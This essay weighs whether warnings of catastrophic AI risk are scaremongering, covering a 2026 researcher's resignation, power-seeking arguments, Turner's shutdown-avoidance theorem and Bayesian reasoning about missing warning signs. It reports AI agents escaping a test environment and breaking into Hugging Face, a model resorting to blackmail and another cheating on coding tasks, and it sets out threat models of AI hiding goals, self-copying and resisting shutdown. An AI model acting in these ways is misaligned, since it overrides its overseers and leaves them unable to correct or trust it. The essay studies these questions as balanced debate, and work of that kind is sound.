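# Are warnings of catastrophic AI risk scaremongering? The critics' arguments and the standard of evidence

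## What the warnings claim and what the critics object to

Warnings of catastrophic AI risk are claims that artificial intelligence could cause mass death, the breakdown of societies or, at the extreme, human extinction. Philosophers and computer scientists have made such claims for years, notably Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. More recently, people who build the technology have made them too, including the heads of some of the largest AI companies. Many other scientists, officials and journalists think the warnings are scaremongering. Scaremongering means spreading alarm that the evidence does not support, even if the person spreading it sincerely believes it.

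### The September 2026 episode

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the AI industry. He had spent four months at Anthropic, after more than two years at its chief rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt".

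Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and he did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

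Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. That figure is his personal judgement, and how much weight such judgements deserve is a separate question. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees at AI companies tended to worry more, and that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also saw a meaningful risk.

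Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within three days. The science writer Ball found this odd in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), since others had been making the same claims for years. Timing may be part of the explanation. Forlini pointed out in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so readers already had a concrete case in mind.

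The official response was quick and mostly hostile. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" in which fears about jobs, data centres and the destruction of humanity had merged in "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, with some cooperation among companies and with government, could deal with the harms. Michael was not neutral. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) also reported that he had helped lead failed negotiations with Anthropic over the safeguards it wanted on military use of its models, and that the company was suing his department. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The following weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and OpenAI's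 chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

President Trump responded on Monday 14 September, posting that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and climate change. Trump's adviser David Sacks had already described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, but he wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026)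 that a widely shared thread casting Coxon as a Democratic operative had no real evidence.

A very similar dispute had taken place three years earlier. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a 22-word sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 people had signed it, including Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, immediately called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Baker argued that talk of hypothetical extinction distracts the public and regulators from existing harms, such as exploited labour, stolen data and the resources AI consumes. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director,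 replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to address only those.

The 2023 sentence gave no date, no probability and no explanation of how extinction would happen. Coxon and Hubinger supplied a date and a probability but still did not explain how it would happen, and much of the critics' impatience comes from that omission.

### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

"AI risk" covers at least three warnings, each dependent on its own chain of events, though people on both sides tend to speak of it as one thing.

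One warning is that people will misuse AI to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. For that to end in disaster, a system must have a *dangerous capability*, an ability that would let it, or a person using it, cause severe harm. An example is finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power grid. Someone with bad intentions must then get access to that capability despite any safeguards and succeed at everything the system can't do for them, such as obtaining materials, working in a laboratory and avoiding the police.

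Two terms help in judging this chain. *Uplift* is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than without it. If 5 in 100 novices could complete one step in making a toxin using the internet alone, and 20 in 100 could do so with a chatbot as well, the uplift would be 15 percentage points. *Marginal risk* is the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. A chatbot that repeats a textbook passage any search engine would find adds almost none. Uplift can be large while marginal risk is small. For example, if the main obstacle to an attack is getting the material, a large uplift in following the instructions may add little danger.

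The warning about loss of control starts from *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, even if no user is malicious. A mild case would be a coding program that is told to make some software pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead. In the version based on Bostrom's, training leaves a very capable system with an unintended goal, which the system hides while people can still correct it. It then copies itself to computers its developers don't control and gathers money, access and influence.

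Richard Seymour, who outlines this chain in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. When researchers speak of its "goals", he says, they are describing a regular pattern in its output, and the theory then wrongly treats that pattern as a cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This is a serious objection, but I doubt that it proves as much as Seymour wants it to.

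A system that reliably acted to prevent its own shutdown would be hard to shut down whatever went on inside it, just as a thermostat with no desires still heats the room. Seymour concedes that describing a model as having goals may be a good way to predict its behaviour in the circumstances researchers have tested. It is still unknown whether the pattern would hold in circumstances nobody has tested, and arguing about the word "goal" can't settle it.

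Loss of control also varies in severity. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage. Most people would survive such a calamity.

For humanity to go extinct, one of the earlier chains, or something like it, would have to run to its end, and the harm would then have to reach people everywhere, including remote places, and defeat everything the survivors do in response. Marcus objects most strongly to this step. He writes that even if we grant that a machine is superintelligent, wants to take over and has no off switch, someone still has to explain how this would kill every human being, and he has never seen anyone do so with sophistication. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best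 attempt, but finds its explanation of this step weak.

This is why catastrophic risk and existential risk should be kept separate. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of mass death or the breakdown of societies, such as from an engineered pandemic that kills a hundred million people. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow. Since extinction is one kind of catastrophe, it can't be more probable than catastrophe in general. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's 10% for extinction must therefore put AI catastrophe at 10% or more. But a low probability of extinction doesn't imply a low probability of catastrophe. A reader whom Marcus persuades about extinction still doesn't know whether AI will help someone start a pandemic, and Marcus himself says that AI poses many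 real risks.

### What "scaremongering" can mean

The critics differ among themselves as much as the warners do. Some say there is no evidence. Forlini complained that Coxon's post was vague and offered no proof, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Both wanted screenshots, emails or specific instances of companies behaving negligently. That is a fair demand, but such documents would show only that the companies were careless, not that AI can kill everyone. Marcus wants a credible path from powerful AI to extinction, which no leaked email would supply.

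Critics of this kind usually want *direct evidence*, an observation of the harm, capability or behaviour itself. A server log of an AI agent breaking into another company's network is direct evidence that the agent can and did break in. Extending a chart of rising test scores to 2030 is an inference, and so is going from the break-in to human extinction. The same log can therefore be direct evidence for one warning and only indirect evidence for another.

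Other critics question the motives behind the warnings. Seymour borrows the scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it, since a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity sounds worth enormous investment. Trump and Sacks suspect a nearly opposite hidden motive, sabotage. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy, and share prices did slip that Monday at the prospect of a slower AI build-out. A company could profit from frightening talk and lose money from strict rules, so Seymour and Trump might each be partly right, but evidence for one accusation tends to count against the other.

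Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, gives an example of the distraction that Baker complained about in 2023. CNN reported that in the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle rightly objects that this misleading report, produced under direct human supervision, got far less attention than imaginary rogue machines. But his example also makes it harder to dismiss catastrophic risk altogether. He thinks the incident could have led to extinction, even though nobody misused the model and it did not escape anyone's control. He is therefore also warning of an AI catastrophe that has not happened, and he infers the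 risk from a near miss.

Finally, Trump argues that slowing down would give China the lead. Someone can hold this view and still think the danger is real, because it is an objection to the remedy. A pause like the one Sanders proposes might do more harm than good, or might just move the danger to another country.

None of these four charges implies any of the others. Seymour says he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger, but he still calls their warnings a sales pitch. Marcus thinks at least some of the companies sincerely believe what they say but are mistaken. Whether someone stands to gain from a warning does not settle whether it is true, and a true warning can still draw attention from a more urgent problem or lead to a bad law. If scaremongering is alarm that the evidence does not support, then only the charge about evidence bears on whether these warnings are scaremongering.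 The other three concern whom to trust, which problems deserve attention and what to do.

Motive does matter when the evidence is someone's word, as it largely was with Coxon. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still holds equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. The lost shares are a good reason to think he meant what he wrote, but they are very weak evidence that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

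## The argument that the evidence is missing

### Claims that no test could refute

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that talk of AI destroying humanity is closer to religion than to science. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, examines his comments on Lex Fridman's podcast premise by premise. His first main objection is that the warnings contain no testable hypothesis, so no observation could show them to be wrong. He counts any such claim as speculation by definition. His second is that the warnings contradict themselves, because they describe a machine clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that it goes wrong through a bug or blind obedience to a rule. He adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and assumes that this claim is extraordinary.

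Knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A fraudster, for example, can understand what a victim wants without sharing that goal. A very capable system could likewise understand exactly what its developers meant and still pursue whatever its training happened to reward. Whether training would produce such a system is an open question, but the idea is not contradictory.

Falsifiability is a harder problem. The claim "If anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies" could be tested by building one, but nobody can do that safely, and if the claim is true, nobody would survive to report the result. The claim is therefore very hard to check. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who holds it with great confidence, though the claim could still be true.

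Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, make a fairer demand in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They agree that it is unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI system's preferences should predict something about existing systems, and they find almost no such predictions in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems alien preferences, much as evolution gave humans an unforeseeable taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this analogy fails because evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds nothing of what an organism learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection directly. They compare training to a child's upbringing.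 A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, they argue, will very probably condemn it too.

The book's online appendix does offer some evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail, a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these cases are rare and show human vices rather than alien ones. They say that treating ordinary friendliness as a possible mask is like suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. This is a good reply to people who refuse to count friendly behaviour as evidence. But the "human drives" theory is not much more testable than its rival, since humans have displayed almost every kind of misbehaviour. And as one reader of the essay objected, preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since even a single superintelligent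 human with selfish aims would be a danger.

Yudkowsky was also more specific on Fridman's podcast than Andreessen's complaint suggests. In Truong and colleagues' reconstruction of his argument, the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or get past security measures. If it can read code and find flaws, it can reach the internet by itself. It then moves to less closely watched computers and improves itself until it can kill everyone. The early steps are testable, and something like them happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has observed anything comparable for the last step, which matters most for extinction.

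Disputes about what counts as evidence are unusual. Truong and colleagues used three language models to compare 7,526 pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk, all from guests on the same podcast, and to find the premises where each pair first diverged. Claims about causes made up 40% of these premises and forecasts 26%. Facts made up only 19%, although they were 39% of all premises. If this sample is representative, a new fact will often fail to settle the argument, because the two sides will disagree about what it leads to.

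### What makes a claim extraordinary

The libertarian magazine Reason applied Andreessen's maxim to the same book. Its article *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the book's thesis an extraordinary claim and the support for it "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is sound. Suppose someone gives a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. To bring them to even odds, the evidence must be about a thousand times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For someone who starts at 1 in 10, it need only be nine times as likely. The maxim doesn't specify a starting probability, though. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low one. But no technology has ever been more capable than the people using it, and it would not be surprising if people fared badly against one that was.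 Calling catastrophic AI risk an extraordinary claim assumes that past technologies are the right comparison.

How much evidence is needed also depends on the strength of the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone *will* die if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Parables and analogies are nowhere near enough to support the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book title, but a reader who rejects it on those grounds may still have no good reason to put the risk below Hubinger's figure.

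### Whether capable systems would seek power

The most careful critique of the theory behind loss of control is *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad. It starts from an argument by another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, who says roughly that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents and there will be strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He concludes that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, and that their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power, which will be an existential catastrophe.

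The usual reason given for expecting AI systems to seek power is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all want it. Thorstad divides this idea into three claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

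Goal Realization is hard to deny, but Carlsmith's argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is a much stronger claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people would want to rule the world even if they could. An AI agent might likewise have other goals that it would refuse to sacrifice for power.

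One way to fill the gap is to argue that developers will deploy misaligned agents, which won't have our scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to worry about it. The argument works only if these agents hardly mind disempowering humanity, or want something else so badly that they would do it anyway.

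The known failures fall far short of that. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Both were very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, now an old model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

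That exchange is weak evidence because what a model says when asked may differ from what it does when its training has rewarded something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix that cheated on coding tasks, could presumably have explained why cheating is wrong. Thorstad's point about degree still holds, though, because cheating on a coding task is far less extreme than deposing humanity.

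Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to replace intuitions of this kind with a proof. In their model an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. They define the agent's power in state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the present state, V* is the total discounted reward from the best available plan, and E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Power is therefore how well the agent can expect to do from now on, averaged over the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues prove that, in a precise sense of "most", states with more options give at least as much power on most reward functions, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. Shutdown leaves only one option, so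 under most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding it.

For example, suppose an agent can accept shutdown or go on to any one of three other final states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18, or 75%, the agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One of his reasons is that the theorem concerns shutdown, while Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense. Even an agent that wanted to save the whales would have more "power" in their sense if it stayed on.

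Thorstad also shows that counting states leads to an odd conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 75% of the time, and the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. Either engineers have an easy solution to the whole problem, or the number of available states is very weak evidence of what an agent will do.

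Thorstad's strongest objection is to the shuffling itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he nearly became one. Neither his upbringing nor AI training assigns values at random. A theorem about what happens under most shuffles is therefore weak evidence about the agents that companies will train.

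Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that it is false. The claim he examines is also stronger than the warners need. It concerns a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith says only that some misaligned systems will seek power. If companies run millions of agents, a very small fraction might be enough to cause a catastrophe, depending on whether a few rogue systems could beat everyone else, including all the other AI systems. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks they couldn't. In Truong and colleagues' reconstruction, he expects capabilities to arrive gradually and well-behaved systems to help defeat the others. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure allows no second chance. Thorstad's paper does not settle this disagreement.

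### Whether anyone can build a superintelligence

None of this matters much if superintelligence is a fantasy, and the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks it is, at least for the companies now chasing it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published two days after Coxon's post, Newport (2026) wrote that we have "no idea how to create such machines", that they may not be possible, and that if they are, many key inventions are still missing. He thinks making language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

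The companies answer that AI will work out the rest. The same idea is central to the standard account of loss of control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out that account step by step. In it, an AI system improves its own design, the improved system is better at making further improvements, and the cycle continues until the system is far more intelligent than humans. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this in 1965. Newport calls the idea a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

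El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tried to support this kind of scepticism with data. He found "exactly zero instances" of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good wrote. According to him, every attempt gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and every major advance in design came from people. He also argued that returns are diminishing, because yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2021 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so a model that already gets most of the questions right has no room to gain another 16 points. The falling gains may only show that the exam has become too easy.

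El Louadi's record also stops in November 2025, and part of it is now out of date. A year later METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought this was mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

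So AI is now speeding up the development of AI, and calling self-improvement a trope from the 1960s is no longer a sufficient objection. People still supervise the work, so this is not what Good described. A faster pace also doesn't show how far language models can improve, so Newport could accept METR's figure and still maintain that they will hit a ceiling.

Newport's claim that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence proves less than it seems to. Nobody knew how to write, line by line, a program that could do what today's models do. Developers trained very large networks and then found out what the networks could do. Lacking a design is less of a barrier to a technology built this way than to a bridge or a reactor. And if we have no idea how to build a superintelligence, it is hard to see how he can be confident that many inventions are missing.

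He does not think the present situation is safe. He calls OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face affair negligent and compares it to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate in the hope that one will win a navigation challenge. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he wants someone to intervene before it gets worse.

### From a hostile superintelligence to extinction

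Marcus concedes more than Newport does. He thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, though he doesn't believe they are trying to take over now or will be any time soon. He complains that nobody has explained how even a hostile superintelligent machine would kill every human. He adds that the "Doomers" underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, even though they are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines.

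A common reply is that nobody should expect such an account. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, and anyone who could name the moves would be a grandmaster too. Similarly, the reply goes, we can't describe a superintelligence's plan because we aren't clever enough to think of it.

The comparison with chess has some force, but less than its supporters think. We know that grandmasters beat amateurs because we have records of countless games, played from equal positions under fixed rules. If the grandmaster starts without a queen and both rooks, the result is no longer obvious. Humanity would start with billions of people, the power stations and nearly all the weapons, and we have no record of contests like that. Losing also doesn't have to mean extinction. The account that Swoboda and colleagues set out ends with an AI system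 so superior that people can't regain control, and doesn't explain at this point how they would all die.

Lawfare similarly concluded that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Marcus is right that this step is the weakest part of the case for extinction.

The better reply to Marcus is that his objection doesn't apply to catastrophes short of extinction, including a permanent loss of control that everyone survives. He would probably partly agree. His advice about the book, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and thinks self-regulation by the companies is not enough.

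### Slow adoption and room for control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to viewing AI as something like a rival species. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and the adoption of those products by people and businesses, with different limits on how fast each can happen. A laboratory can train a better model in months, but a hospital has to test it, insure it, retrain staff and change its procedures. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

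The same view leads Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) to argue, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that society has many points at which to intervene, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, since many of the limits on its power are outside the system. For example, a bank can refuse to open an account for even a brilliant model. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. They don't use "normal" to mean harmless or predictable, and they admit that chatbots' part in some users' psychosis surprised most observers.

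Much of this is persuasive, and it is a useful correction for people who infer social consequences directly from test scores. But the claim that risks arise only at deployment is weak. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to adopt them. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research as soon as they have trained it, and procurement rules don't slow criminals down. Adoption may be slow on average but still very fast in the few places where a disaster would start.

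Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. But a reader can learn very little about the worst cases from a median. If AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90% chance of developing much like electricity, the median outcome would be that it develops much like electricity. Someone can therefore accept nearly everything in their essay and still be very worried about a catastrophe.

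### How much the absence of signs proves

Some critics treat the absence of evidence as evidence of safety. El Louadi argues that sixty years without self-improvement or strategic misalignment demand "a Bayesian update toward skepticism". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how large that update should be.

Suppose you initially think there is a 10% chance that AI poses a real danger of catastrophe, and a 50% chance that we would have seen clear signs by now if it does. Assume for simplicity that safe AI never produces such signs. Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. AI is dangerous in 100 of them, and signs have appeared in 50 of those. If we have seen no signs, our world is among the other 50 dangerous ones or the 900 safe ones. The chance that AI is dangerous is then 50 out of 950, or about 5.3%.

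In general, if the starting estimate is p and the chance that a real danger would have shown itself is s, the new estimate is p(1 − s) / (1 − ps). With p at 10%, everything depends on s:

| Chance that a real danger would have shown itself by now | Estimate after seeing no signs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Barnett and colleagues belong near the bottom of the table. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that AI plots murder when it faces situations its training never covered. Millions of people use AI in such situations every day, and hardly anyone has caught it doing this. Another reader of their essay belongs near the top, because he thinks there are good reasons to expect the worst behaviour only from very capable systems. Yudkowsky would go further, since he expects a superintelligent system to conceal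 what it is doing. Both positions are coherent, but someone who puts s near zero can't also claim that the lack of signs supports the warning, because at best it leaves the estimate unchanged.

El Louadi's sixty years are much weaker evidence than they appear. For most of that time no computer could have begun to redesign itself, so s was close to zero whether or not Good was right. Only the last few years provide any test of Good's claim.

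Repeated clean results would make the critics' case much stronger. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI found problems and fixed them. If each of the five generations had an independent 50% chance of showing signs of a real danger, five clean results would lower the 10% estimate to about 0.3%. But if the danger begins only at a level of capability that none of the five had reached, their results don't test for it, and the estimate should stay at 10%.

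The calculation so far assumes that we have seen no warning signs, which was easier to say in 2025 than it is now. If we count the Hugging Face break-in as a sign, the estimate also depends on how likely such an event would be if AI were not a catastrophic danger. Suppose the chance of seeing a sign is still 50% if the danger is real. If safe but badly managed AI would produce a break-in like this 30% of the time, the estimate rises from 10% to about 16%. If safe AI would produce one only 5% of the time, it rises to about 53%. Newport blames the break-in entirely on OpenAI, which he says took a common kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and contained it poorly. If he is right, the break-in was about as likely whether or not AI is a catastrophic danger, and the estimate should stay close to 10%.

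## The argument that the warnings serve their authors and hide present harms

### Danger as advertising

In July 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, connected the two. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI has always talked about how dangerous its models are, and that investors hear this as "a story of how powerful their language models are". According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), which carried the agency's report, other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, so the break-in should not have been very surprising.

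This explanation fits AI better than it does most products. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of what they sold. But the harm cigarettes cause doesn't make them more useful, whereas a model that can break into a company's servers can also find the flaws in them before a criminal does, and companies will pay for that.

Newport named this style of publicity "doom trolling" in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a guest essay for the New York Times in June 2026. He was responding to "When A.I. Builds Itself", a report in which Anthropic warned that AI might be getting closer to designing its own successors and that people might lose control of them. The company thought slowing down would be good if possible, but suggested that it would have to keep going for as long as less cautious developers did. Newport asks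 readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may start bursting into flames and that the company can do nothing about it.

He thinks there are only two explanations. If the companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and use all their resources to make everyone else stop. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a small number of shareholders.

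A company may also believe that the danger is real but that, if it quit, less careful competitors would build the same thing slightly later. Newport replies that when American biotech companies worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, they lobbied for limits instead of hurrying to clone people before China could. So a company that means what it says should at least ask for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already called for regulation, as Newport acknowledges, and in September he asked for much more. That counts somewhat against the cynical explanation, unless the company stands to gain from the rules themselves.

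Even if Newport's argument succeeds, it is about the companies' character rather than the danger itself, and one of his two explanations allows that the danger may be real. He does address the danger directly in *Dear AI Companies*, his summary of the essay, where he assures readers that it is "completely possible" to build revolutionary products with this technology without moving towards existential harm. But he supports that claim only with his authority as a computer scientist.

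Newport's best evidence of cynicism is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model. In April 2026 the company said it would not release the model publicly because its skill at finding software flaws could do severe damage. In June it released a version with guardrails, and Newport wonders why it could not have added them in April. There may be an innocent explanation, since the company had meanwhile given the model to a few organisations so they could repair their software. If the April announcement was a publicity stunt, it went badly wrong, because the government then put the models on an export-control list and Anthropic had to withdraw them for a while.

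In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus blames independent campaigners more than the companies. He argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up by insisting that it would soon match human abilities across the board. This, he says, gave the companies free publicity, made them "tremendously wealthy" and convinced governments that they had to have the technology. He thinks most of the campaigners meant well.

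The evidence for this causal claim is thin. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT's release is the simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted the money and caused the alarm. I find that more plausible than Marcus's account, though campaigners could still have contributed to the boom.

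The order of events is also a problem for this argument. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when he had a very valuable company to promote, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. Fear may have helped OpenAI attract staff and donors early on, and Altman may have dropped it when it no longer helped, but that explanation doesn't extend easily to the rest of the industry. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also had plenty to gain from making AI sound powerful, yet in 2016 Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Huang compared AI to a microwave oven.

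Some of the companies' warnings are legal disclosures rather than marketing. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that both Anthropic and OpenAI must disclose risks in their share prospectuses. These disclosures are little evidence of what anyone believes, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits.

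### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain, usually the largest ones. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to bring this about. The mechanism is familiar from other industries. If a compulsory safety audit cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million could not operate. The large company might therefore welcome the rule despite its cost.

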